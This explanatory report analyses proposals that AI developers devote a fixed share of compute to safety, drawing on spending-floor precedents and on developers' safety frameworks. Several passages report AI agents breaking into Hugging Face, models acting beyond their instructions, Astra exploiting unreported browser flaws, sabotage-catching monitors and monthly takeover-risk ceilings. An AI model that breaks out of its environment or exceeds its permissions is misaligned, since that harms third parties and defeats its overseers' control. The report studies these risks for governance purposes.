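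In this model, a developer has a reason to promise a safety share even if its rivals have not. If it can convince them that it will invest more in safety and move more slowly, they should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In the earlier example of two labs with 10 spare units each, a promise by one lab achieved nothing because neither lab's best choice depended on what the other did. Here a promise can change a rival's choice, but only if the rival believes it. OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have been a poor test of this, since its rivals could not see how many chips the safety team received.

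The model supports the general idea of a minimum share for every firm, but not a particular number such as one third. A common minimum would relieve some of the pressure to race, and UChicago Harris suggests that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation. Firms in a crowded industry would have to change more to meet the same minimum, because they would otherwise spend a smaller share on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues claim only that commitment devices, mergers and similar measures can improve matters "in some environments".

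The firms in these models make one decision and stick to it, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Real developers watch each other and adjust, so Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can respond to each other over time. According to the summary in Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), they find that the firms may race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. A safety share might therefore need outside checks on what a developer's internal models can do, as well as on its chips.

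### The return on safety research

A government using these models to set the share would need to know how much an extra unit of safety research reduces the risk, but all three models assume an answer. Gan infers one from guesses about a pause, Jones supposes that a year's output would remove half of the removable risk and then tries other values, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a trade-off between safety and speed without measuring it in real firms.

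The return on safety research matters most for deciding how much to spend in total. Once Gan's regulator has decided how much service customers can lose, uncertainty about productivity hardly changes how to divide the compute. But productivity should matter a great deal in deciding how much service to give up. If productivity were a quarter of the baseline, customers would lose more than a tenth of their service for a reduction in risk of about one point, whereas at the baseline nearly the same loss reduces it by 17 points. Jones, by contrast, lets the return determine the total, and his answer ranges from nothing to a large part of the economy.

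Gan lists four measurements that would test the model: the compute used for research, the compute customers use or leave idle, progress in capabilities, and the rate at which particular safety work reduces the assessed danger. Companies could log the compute, and outsiders can estimate progress from benchmarks. The effect of safety work on danger is much harder to measure, and Gan rules out using counts of publications or evaluation tasks as a substitute.

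Suppose a team spends 2 units of compute on a new monitor that catches 90 percent of staged sabotage attempts, up from 60 percent with the old one, which cuts missed attempts in the test by three quarters. To estimate the return on that compute, the team would need to know how often a future model would attempt sabotage, whether real attempts would resemble the staged ones, and how many of the missed attempts would lead to disaster. It would also need to know what another 2 units would achieve, since it may already have made the easiest improvements.

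## Spending-share rules outside AI and their measured effects

No government has required AI developers to spend a set share of their research resources on safety, so nobody has measured how such a rule changes their research. But governments have set spending shares in other fields, and some of the results are known.

| Rule | Minimum share | Of what | For what | If the spender falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
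| India's Companies Act 2013 | 2% | Average profit over three years | Social responsibility | At first, it had to explain why |
| US medical loss ratio, from 2011 | 80% or 85% | Insurance premiums | Medical care and quality | It refunds its customers |
| NATO guideline, pledged in 2014 | 2% | National output (GDP) | Defence | Its allies put pressure on it |
| Human Genome Project, from 1990 | 3% to 5% | Genome research budget | Ethical, legal and social research | From 1993, one agency would break the law |

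### India's 2 percent for social responsibility

Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied Section 135 of India's Companies Act, the first law in the world to require companies to spend part of their profits on good causes. The law covers any company with a net worth above 5 billion rupees (about $77 million at the time), sales above 10 billion rupees, or a net profit above 50 million rupees. The company must set up a board committee and spend at least 2 percent of its average profit over the last three years on social responsibility. The government's broad list of suitable causes includes education, health, the environment and the arts. Spending in the normal course of business does not count, nor does spending that benefits the company's own employees.

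The rule took effect in the financial year that ended in March 2015. At first, a company could spend less than 2 percent if it gave its reasons. If it neither spent the money nor explained why, it faced a fine of 10,000 rupees (about $150), plus 1,000 rupees for each further day.

Many more companies began to spend something. Dharmapala and Khanna compared companies above and below the law's thresholds, using data on nearly 4,000 listed companies, and estimate that the law made covered companies about 33 percentage points more likely to report any such spending. Some of that increase may come from better reporting, because most companies did not have to disclose this spending before 2015 and the study treats missing figures as zero.

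The evidence is better for the largest companies because the securities regulator had already told the top 100 to disclose their spending. Dharmapala and Khanna found usable figures for 55 of them in both years.

| | Share of profit, 2014 | Share of profit, 2015 | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 companies that started below 2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | Rose from 14.1 to 22.6 billion rupees |
| 10 companies that started at 2% or more | 2.7% | 2.2% | Fell from 16.4 to 13.0 billion rupees |

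Total spending rose by about 16 percent, but cuts by the ten generous companies offset 40 percent of the increase from the other 45. In 2014 the share each company spent varied widely. A year later a large group spent exactly 2 percent, and companies had moved toward that figure from above and below.

Chance could produce a similar pattern, since companies with an unusually high or low share one year tend to move closer to the average the next. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this. The typical company in the group spent about 1 percent in 2014, so if chance alone explained the pattern, companies spending between 1 and 2 percent should have cut their spending. Instead, they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points. The sample is still very small, and the law covered every large company, so there were no unaffected large companies to compare them with.

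The minimum may have become a norm because it made a reputation for generosity more expensive. A company that spends 4 percent stands out when most others spend nothing. Once everyone spends 2 percent, it might need to spend 8 percent to stand out as much, and it may decide that this costs too much. Alternatively, managers may have taken the legal minimum as the right amount. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

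A safety floor could likewise lead the most careful AI developer to do less safety research. Suppose five labs have 100 units of compute each. Four use 2 units for safety, and the fifth uses 12, partly because this attracts recruits. A law then requires every lab to use at least 5 percent. If the four rise to 5 units and the fifth falls to 5, the total rises from 20 units to 25, but the lab that probably knew most about safety research now does less than half as much of it.

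The Indian companies may also have paid for their new social spending by cutting other expenses. After the law took effect, the fraction of covered companies that advertised fell relative to companies the law did not cover. Among smaller companies, the drop was about as large but not statistically significant. Advertising and social spending both buy goodwill, so a company can partly substitute one for the other. An AI developer might similarly meet a safety floor by cutting safety work that the official definition leaves out, such as grants to outside researchers. Its reported safety share would then rise by more than its total safety work.

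Investors expected the rule to cost companies about as much as it required them to spend. When news of the plan broke in August 2010, the spending was expected to be compulsory, and companies just above the profit threshold lost 2.6 to 3.3 percent of their market value compared with those just below it. The loss was concentrated among companies that did not advertise and so had no advertising budget to cut. A second study, *Who Benefits from Mandatory CSR?*, also found that the mandate reduced the value of companies overall, although consumer-goods companies that had already spent voluntarily benefited from their social programmes.

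Companies could easily miss the 2 percent target because they were allowed to explain a shortfall instead of making it up. Of 53 large companies with usable data for the first year, only about a third spent that much. Nearly all the others gave explanations, which Dharmapala and Khanna found "often not particularly compelling". Companies wrote that the rule was new, or that they had not found enough worthy causes in time, and several promised to make up the difference later. Since 2021, an explanation has no longer been enough. Companies must pay any unspent money into a government fund, or into a special account if it belongs to a continuing project, and can be fined if they don't.

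Some safety research benefits the AI developer that pays for it, whereas building a school does not improve a cement company's product. A developer that already spends more than the minimum may therefore have better reasons to continue than the ten Indian companies had. But it could not increase its spending as quickly as a cement company, which can donate to an existing charity.

### The 80 percent rule for American health insurers

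The share of premiums that a health insurer spends on its customers' medical care is called its medical loss ratio. President Obama's health reform, the Affordable Care Act, set a minimum for this ratio from 2011. It is 80 percent for policies that individuals and small employers buy and 85 percent for those that large employers buy. The official calculation is roughly

ratio = (medical claims + quality improvement) / (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees).

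Quality improvement includes programmes to reduce medical errors. An insurer calculates a separate ratio for each state and each part of the market. If a ratio is too low, the insurer refunds the difference to its customers. For example, if it collects $100 in premiums from individuals and spends $79 on their care, it owes them $1. Insurers paid more than $1 billion in refunds for 2011 and almost $2.8 billion in total by the end of 2015.

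Congress hoped that the rule would lower premiums. In *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance*, Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2018) explain why it might raise medical costs instead. Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and spends $3 on staff who negotiate with hospitals, which keeps its claims at $70 rather than $80. (Its other expenses are left out.)

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
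|---|---|---|
| It negotiates, and claims are $70 | Keeps $27 | Refunds $10 and keeps $17 |
| It stops negotiating, and claims are $80 | Keeps $20 | Keeps $20 |

Without the rule, negotiating earns the insurer an extra $7. With the rule, the insurer must refund the whole saving to its customers, and it loses the $3 it paid its staff to negotiate. It could also comply by cutting premiums to $87.50, since $70 is 80 percent of that, but it would then keep only $14.50 after paying its staff, unless the lower price brought in enough new customers to make up the difference. The easiest way for the insurer to raise the share of premiums it spends on claims is to let claims grow.

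Insurers behaved much as this example predicts. Cicala and colleagues followed 184 insurers in the individual market from 2005 to 2013 and compared those whose ratios had usually been below the minimum with those that already complied. The first group had been about 8 percentage points short on average, and the rule raised its ratios by about 7 points. Its medical claims per customer rose by about 7 percent more than predicted from past trends and the other insurers' claims, and by as much as 11 percent more in 2013. Premiums did not fall lastingly. One version of the analysis shows a drop in the first year, but most of it soon disappeared. In the group market, where most insurers were closer to complying, claims rose by about 2 percent, though this estimate is imprecise.

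Customers may still have benefited. Claims could have risen because insurers paid hospitals higher prices or because they covered more of their customers' bills, and the data cannot separate the two. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase had probably reduced what patients paid out of pocket. The study also compares one group of insurers with another, so it would miss any effect the rule had on both.

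The insurers relabelled surprisingly little administrative work as quality improvement. Quality spending was only about 1 percent of premiums, so an insurer would have had to inflate it many times over to close a gap of 8 points, and regulators might have noticed. In years when insurers owed refunds, the permitted adjustments raised their ratios by only about 2 points more than other insurers' ratios.

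An AI developer could relabel its spending much more easily than a health insurer could. Every medical claim involves a bill from a hospital or doctor, so an insurer cannot easily report advertising as medical care. An experiment that a lab runs on its own chips generates no outside bill, and it may serve both safety and capability.

A lab could also inflate its safety spending the way the insurers inflated their claims. Suppose it has to use 20 units of compute for safety but needs only 12 for the safety work it wants to do. It could run the same evaluations several times, or on larger models than necessary, until it had used all 20. This problem is less serious for labs than for insurers in one respect, because safety research is open-ended and a lab can put spare units into another safety project. Whether it looks for a good one depends on how much it cares about the results.

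According to Cicala and colleagues, the federal agency that runs the insurance rule estimates customers' savings by calculating how much higher premiums would be for today's claims at the old ratios. This assumes that the rule had no effect on claims, so the agency counts a higher ratio as a saving even if it came entirely from higher costs. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake by treating a rising safety share as proof of safer models.

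Many states had required minimum ratios before the federal law, often with little effect. In states that required at least 75 percent in the individual market, plans that fell short provided more than 40 percent of coverage in 2010. State officials typically used the ratio to approve premium increases in advance, based on what insurers expected to spend, and did not check actual spending afterward. The federal rule uses actual claims and requires automatic refunds, which is probably why insurers responded to it so quickly.

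### NATO's 2 percent for defence

NATO defence ministers first agreed on a guideline of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence in 2006. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, national leaders meeting in Wales endorsed the guideline, and countries below 2 percent said they would aim to move toward it within ten years. The leaders also agreed that at least 20 percent of defence spending should go to major equipment, including related research. Countries faced no penalty for missing either figure.

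| Year | Countries' record on the 2 percent guideline |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Three met it |
| 2024 | More than ten were still below it |
| 2025, as estimated during the year | All met it |
| 2025, as revised in July 2026 | Albania, Slovenia and the Czech Republic missed it |
| 2026, as estimated in July | Only Slovenia is below it |

The 2014 count of NATO members meeting the 2 percent target comes from Defence Matters, and the 2024 count from Modern Diplomacy's *All NATO members meet 2% defence spending goal* (2025). All members were announced to have met the target in 2025, but revised figures showed that not all had. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, explains that the first figures were based on countries' spending plans and the revised ones on what they had spent. Albania had spent only 1.48 percent of GDP, well below its planned share, according to The Straits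 Times' *Five NATO members seen to spend over 3.5% of GDP* (2026). As with the American states' insurance rules, the share based on plans looked better than the actual one. An AI developer that reported how it planned to use its chips could be just as inaccurate without lying.

It is hard to know how much of the increase the guideline caused. NATO's European members and Canada together raised their defence spending from 1.4 percent of GDP in 2014 to 2.3 percent in 2025, but in that period Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and President Trump threatened to withdraw American protection from countries that spent too little. The biggest spenders in 2026 are Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland, which spend between 4.7 and 5.3 percent of GDP. All four border Russia and would surely have armed themselves even without a target.

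NATO's 2 percent guideline seems to have mattered more to countries that felt less threatened. In the revised figures for 2025, ICDS counts 12 members that only just passed 2 percent. Fear of Russia alone would probably not have put so many budgets just above the same round number. The cluster resembles India's spike at 2 percent, although NATO members mostly approached the number from below.

NATO members relied on pressure from one another rather than a penalty. Before the alliance's summit in Ankara in July 2026, Albania was warned that it might lose the right to host the next one, according to *NAVO* (2026), a report in the Dutch newspaper Metro. Albania and the Czech Republic raised their defence budgets and are now expected to pass 2 percent. Such pressure depends on reliable figures. NATO has published data on its members' defence spending since 1963, using a common definition, so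 each government knows which of the others are behind. No similar published figures existed for OpenAI's 20 percent pledge.

That definition still leaves governments some room in deciding what to count. Under NATO's (2026) definition, defence spending includes soldiers' pensions and research projects that never produce a weapon. It can also include part of the cost of police forces and coast guards, in proportion to the members who have military training and equipment and could realistically be sent abroad to support an army. Civil defence does not count. Janes, a defence intelligence company, puts Montenegro's core defence spending in 2026 below 1 percent of GDP, whereas NATO estimates that every member with armed forces except Slovenia spends 2 percent or more. Some of that gap may come from differences in timing or coverage rather than creative accounting, but it shows how much the reported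 share can depend on who calculates it.

The usual criticism of the guideline is that it measures money and not military strength. A country could reach 2 percent by raising pensions, without gaining any ability to fight. A recession could also raise its share. If a country spends $9 billion on defence and its GDP falls from $500 billion to $450 billion, its share rises from 1.8 to 2 percent with no new spending. Spending can also fail to produce anything. ICDS mentions the cancellation of the Future Combat Air System, a European fighter-jet project, and NATO's definition counts money spent on developing such projects in full.

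NATO's rule that 20 percent of defence spending should go to equipment limits how much of a budget can go to salaries and pensions. ICDS expects every member except Norway to meet it in 2026. An AI developer's safety share could include a similar requirement, such as a minimum for research as distinct from filters and monitoring. But a country can meet the equipment rule by buying tanks that do not work with its allies' radios, so NATO also gives its members capability targets, which describe the forces they are supposed to provide.

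In 2025 NATO members agreed on a new target of 5 percent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 percent is to go to core defence and is supposed to meet the capability targets. Up to another 1.5 percent covers looser purposes such as protecting infrastructure, defending computer networks, innovation and strengthening the defence industry. According to NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026), five members are expected to reach 3.5 percent for core defence in 2026, while 17 are expected to reach 1.5 percent in the looser category. Some countries may have been spending heavily on these things all along, but relabelling usually starts with such spending, since a government can count a bridge it was going to build anyway as a contribution to military transport.

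The new target also has a schedule, which OpenAI's pledge lacked. Each country is to submit annual plans showing a credible path to 3.5 percent, and the members will review their progress in 2029. But Janes forecasts that members other than the United States will average only 2.5 percent in 2030, which would leave most of the increase to the final five years.

Peer pressure is less promising for AI developers than for NATO members for two reasons. Governments publish their budgets and legislatures debate them, whereas a company treats its use of chips as a trade secret. The other NATO members also badly need the United States, which can threaten to leave them less protected. No AI developer has that kind of power over its rivals, though a government that buys a lot of AI services might have it over developers.

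### The Human Genome Project's 3 to 5 percent

The closest match to an AI safety share comes from the Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003 and set out to read the full sequence of human DNA. Two American agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, paid for most of the work. In 1988 James Watson, who was about to run the NIH's part of the project, announced that some of its budget would go to studying the ethical and social problems the project might create. The NIH set aside about 3 percent at first and later 5 percent, while the Department of Energy set aside 3 percent. A 1993 law made 5 percent the minimum for the NIH. The programme became known as ELSI, for "ethical, legal and social implications".

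The agencies that funded the Human Genome Project paid for both a powerful new technology and research into its dangers, and they set the budget for that research as a fraction of the project's budget. The project cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, and 3 to 5 percent of that is roughly $80 million to $135 million. This was a lot of money for philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, whose research is cheap compared with sequencing DNA.

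ELSI paid for research on privacy, whether insurers and employers should see people's genetic information, how to get proper consent from research participants, and how doctors should introduce genetic tests. It funded studies of how to offer testing to people who might carry the gene for cystic fibrosis. It also paid for teaching materials and public education.

The reserved share meant that this work didn't have to compete with sequencing for money. Biologists could always have used more for their machines, so ethics grants from the general budget would have left a little less for sequencing. OpenAI's Superalignment team did have to compete for resources, asking for chips every quarter. Because the ELSI money arrived every year, scholars could train students and build careers on it. The field outlasted the project, and the NIH still funds it. Canada and several European countries started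 similar programmes for their own genome research.

People have argued about the programme's influence since the early 1990s. Some critics complained that it produced studies but had no way of turning them into policy. A committee of the House of Representatives made this criticism in 1992 and wanted an independent body to review genetic policy. Critics also doubted that scholars who depended on a genome agency for grants would ask whether parts of its work should go ahead.

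Supporters can point to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars American health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. A task force connected to ELSI had recommended in 1993 that such information should not affect access to health insurance. But the law came 15 years later and does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. Patients' groups and many scientists had also campaigned for it, and a number of states had already passed their own laws. ELSI research probably helped by describing the problem early and giving legislators material to draw on, but there is no good way to measure its effect.

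There is therefore much stronger evidence that a protected share can build a research field than that the field will change what powerful institutions do. A safety share for AI developers would need to do both. ELSI scholars mostly studied how other people should use genetic knowledge and were not expected to make sequencing machines safer. AI safety researchers are supposed to produce methods that developers apply to their own models, so their work achieves little if developers ignore it.

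ELSI research also had advantages that much AI safety research lacks. It was easier to distinguish from the rest of the project. A study of insurance law is clearly different from work on DNA sequencing, so the agencies could not have met their 5 percent by relabelling laboratory work. The scholars worked mostly at universities, competed openly for grants, published their findings and needed no sequencing machines.

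The agencies were also under less commercial pressure than an AI company, though in 1998 a private company, Celera, set out to sequence the genome faster than the public project, which sped up its own work in response. The law still required the NIH to reserve its 5 percent, but Celera had no such requirement. A company in the NIH's position that had made only a voluntary promise could have cut its ethics budget to keep up.

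The 1993 law let the NIH spend less than 5 percent in a year when it received too few good proposals, if its genome director certified this to Congress. This exception is a sensible protection against waste, and a safety share that rises quickly could use a similar one. But the NIH did not stand to profit from finding the proposals inadequate. An AI developer judging its own safety projects might often find them inadequate when it was most short of chips.

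## The record of outcome commitments by AI developers

Most of the outcome commitments AI developers have made since 2023 are if-then commitments, the kind that Bengio and colleagues called for. The developer sets a threshold for a dangerous capability in advance and tests its new models for that capability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add the required safeguards or stop, regardless of how much it has spent on safety.

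### Two thresholds

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. One threshold in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect that May, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model can do this, Anthropic must make it hard for users to get such help and for criminals to steal the model's weights.

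Anthropic had to act on this threshold almost immediately. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had not established that the model was over the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the stronger protections. The written rule worked, although eight days before the release Anthropic had made it easier to meet by removing some well-placed insiders from the list of thieves it had to guard against.

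OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. For each kind, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development.

OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

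OpenAI had not written that standard when it made the promise, and it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On a literal reading, OpenAI could end the halt as soon as it specified a standard, though a separate passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review from the time, complained that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

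### Allowances for competitors

OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce it, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are. Rodriguez's paraphrase of the clause, "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", leaves out these conditions.

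There is a sensible argument for such a clause, since a strict filter at OpenAI blocks honest users and stops few attackers if anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model. But the clause requires OpenAI to be more protective than the careless developer, not the rest of the industry. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 percent of attempted attacks, a second lab's stop 90 percent and a third's stop 30 percent. OpenAI could drop to 35 percent and still be more protective than the third lab. If the second lab had the same clause, it could weaken its safeguards too. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition. The company did not invoke the clause when it announced its decisions about Astra in August and September 2026.

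Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's safety work, regular risk reports with provisions for outside review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

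A test result could oblige Anthropic to stop under its old policy, but the new one mostly requires it to explain why it thinks the risk is acceptable. It did so in August 2026, when it argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that "we remain free" to pause even when the policy does not require it, which commits it to nothing because every company has that freedom. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July.

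The February revision is the clearest failure of a written rule in this record. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause before announcing any pause under it, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept the promise if doing so had seriously hurt it. Anthropic made the revision openly, in a dated document with a changelog, so outsiders could see which promise had been removed, but they had no way to stop the change.

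### Astra and the Critical rule

OpenAI's Critical rule had its first test six months later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. That conclusion led to the security restrictions that stopped many Astra jobs. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

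OpenAI had defined the threshold in writing more than a year earlier, so its staff did not have to argue about what would count as too dangerous while a valuable model was waiting. They acted within a day on preliminary evidence.

But OpenAI did not fully "halt further development". On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements and that many other workloads were still paused. OpenAI could fairly have answered that it had not yet found Astra to be Critical and was writing the missing standard as it went. Still, it had expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, and it was now planning the update when it might already have such a model.

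OpenAI chose to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks, though its framework did not require it to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company paused some of its frontier training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so that it could isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. The framework requires only that OpenAI review its safeguards when there is reasonable evidence that they are not working.

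OpenAI's explanations of the pause are not fully consistent. Its August post mentions both the break-in and the early results on Astra, but it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman wrote on X that "we always said we would take action if we felt" that capabilities were outstripping safety, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. Such a feeling can prompt a decision, but it gives outsiders no threshold to check. Fortune called the pause the first time OpenAI had halted parts of its development over safety.

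OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. During the hold, it set new safety and security requirements for the run's training environment and made the restart conditional on meeting them. It restarted the run once it had judged for itself that it had met them.

### The designation and the restricted release

On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Chrome. During this test Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment by experts, it built an attack that escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the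 host computer.

OpenAI released the model two days later, initially limiting access to its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The framework required enough safeguards before release but did not specify which. OpenAI therefore had to impose some restriction, but it decided at the time how strict that restriction would be.

When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on further filters and monitoring to catch the other 8.5 percent, and concluded that the combination "sufficiently minimize[s]" the risk. This was a matter of judgement because the framework sets no figure, and OpenAI might have reached the same conclusion with a refusal rate of 80 or 99 percent. The restrictions did have a downside for OpenAI, which warned customers that the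 safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### The releases and training runs held back later

At the end of September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and reports that the company had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behaviour. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in safety tests.

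Neither report mentions a threshold that the model crossed, and the framework does not specify how often a model may exceed its instructions. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend against any release if it thinks the safeguards are inadequate, so OpenAI may have followed the framework's procedure, but it seems to have made the decision afresh rather than applied a rule set in advance. Withholding this model was also easier than withholding the first Astra would have been, because OpenAI already had a flagship model on sale.

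Anthropic's six-week training delay in November was also a new decision, not one its policy required. Amodei wrote that if Anthropic ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". That has the form of an if-then commitment, but it includes no test for whether the condition has been met.

Much of the restraint in 2026 came from new decisions about problems that the rules had not anticipated. OpenAI's framework mostly covers what a model can do, whereas the break-in and the trouble with GPT-6.1 Astra involved what models did without permission. But such decisions are easy to reverse, as are that year's one-off shifts of staff and compute.

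### Safety cases before training

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training continues. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines what counts as safe enough, the arguments explain why the system meets the objective, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets out the conditions under which the safety case holds, including who can use the system and which safeguards are running.

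For a training run, the objective might be that the model does not break into any outside system. The developer could argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would catch an attempt in time, and that the model has shown no tendency to try. The evidence would include results from simulated attacks on the training environment. A reviewer then looks for gaps. For instance, if the monitors run on the same network as the model, one break-in might defeat both the isolation and the monitoring. If the developer later gives the model a new tool, the developer must revise the case to cover it.

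Under an ordinary if-then commitment, training continues when people are unsure, and stops only if somebody finds that the model has reached a capability threshold. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so training waits until the developer has made a convincing argument that it is safe. The developer has to defend its thresholds as well as show that a model is below them.

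Safety cases spread through industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on checklists of design rules. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics think safety cases can create false assurance and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners consider them effective. A developer can defend a weak AI model by showing that it is incapable of serious harm, but nobody can make that argument about Astra's hacking. The developer then has to show that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not misuse its abilities. The more basic problem for AI is that researchers do not yet know how to establish either reliably for very capable systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) still described the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

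### Pachocki's shared limits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November 2026 that developers agree on common capability limits. They would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to reach "a certain concrete milestone". His example was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Altman backed the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*.

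A shared limit, like a law that binds every company, would weaken the competitive pressure that led OpenAI to write its clause about competitors and Anthropic to drop its pledge.

Pachocki would set the limits partly by perplexity. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the values he published, which are logarithms. The last column gives the corresponding perplexities, assuming the logarithms are natural. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

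| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Pachocki does not propose the last range as the limit, and he does not know what the new abilities would be. But the table shows that a limit would have to be precise. The model that began solving open problems is only 0.06 from the top of that range, so an error of a few hundredths could decide whether a company has to stop. OpenAI's values come from tests on its own private code, and other companies use different data, so their figures are not comparable. Because perplexity does not measure abilities that a model gains after pretraining, a company near the limit could also move its compute into later training and keep improving its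 models.

An advantage of perplexity is that developers can measure it during pretraining. Rodriguez points out that tests for dangerous abilities usually detect them only once a model is nearly dangerous, when hackers could already steal it.

The proposal is still far from a commitment. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open what the milestone is, how to measure it and who would verify it, and no other developer had publicly agreed to the proposal when the article appeared.

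### A monthly ceiling on risk

The AI Futures Project prefers a direct limit on risk. In its example, each company would be allowed a risk of roughly 1 percent per month that AI systems irreversibly take over.

This is the worked example from which Gan took the 18-month period and the 75 percent risk at full speed, and the ceiling is meant to bring that risk down to about 40 percent. The AI Futures Project does not show how it gets from 40 percent to a monthly figure, but the arithmetic works if each company's risk in each month is a separate chance of disaster. A 40 percent chance of takeover leaves a 60 percent chance of avoiding it. Three companies operating for 18 months make 54 company-months, and the world has to get through all of them. The monthly risk r must therefore satisfy

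(1 − r)^54 = 0.60,

which gives r = 0.94 percent, or roughly 1 percent. For the full-speed race the right side is 0.25 and r is about 2.5 percent, so the ceiling would cut each company's monthly risk by a little under two thirds.

The total is sensitive to the number of companies and the length of the period.

| Companies | Months | Total risk if each company incurs 1% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17% |
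| 3 | 18 | 42% |
| 4 | 18 | 52% |
| 3 | 30 | 60% |

A regulator would have to lower the ceiling when another company reached the frontier or when the period grew longer. Otherwise a slower race could end up more dangerous in total, even if every company obeyed the rule. The early months may also be safer than the later ones. If each company incurred only 0.5 percent a month for the first year, the ceiling for the last six months could be 1.8 percent with the same total of 40 percent. (All these sums treat the companies' risks as independent. If one undiscovered flaw would defeat all three companies at once, the total would be lower.)

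The AI Futures Project calls a risk of 1 percent a month "enormously high". American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. In the sketch of an AI safety case by Buhl and colleagues, a one in ten million yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is unacceptable. A company at the monthly ceiling would have a yearly risk of about 11 percent, which is more than a million times as high, and the event would be far worse. Yet the AI Futures Project thinks companies might find even 1 percent a month extremely difficult to achieve while their models are improving so fast.

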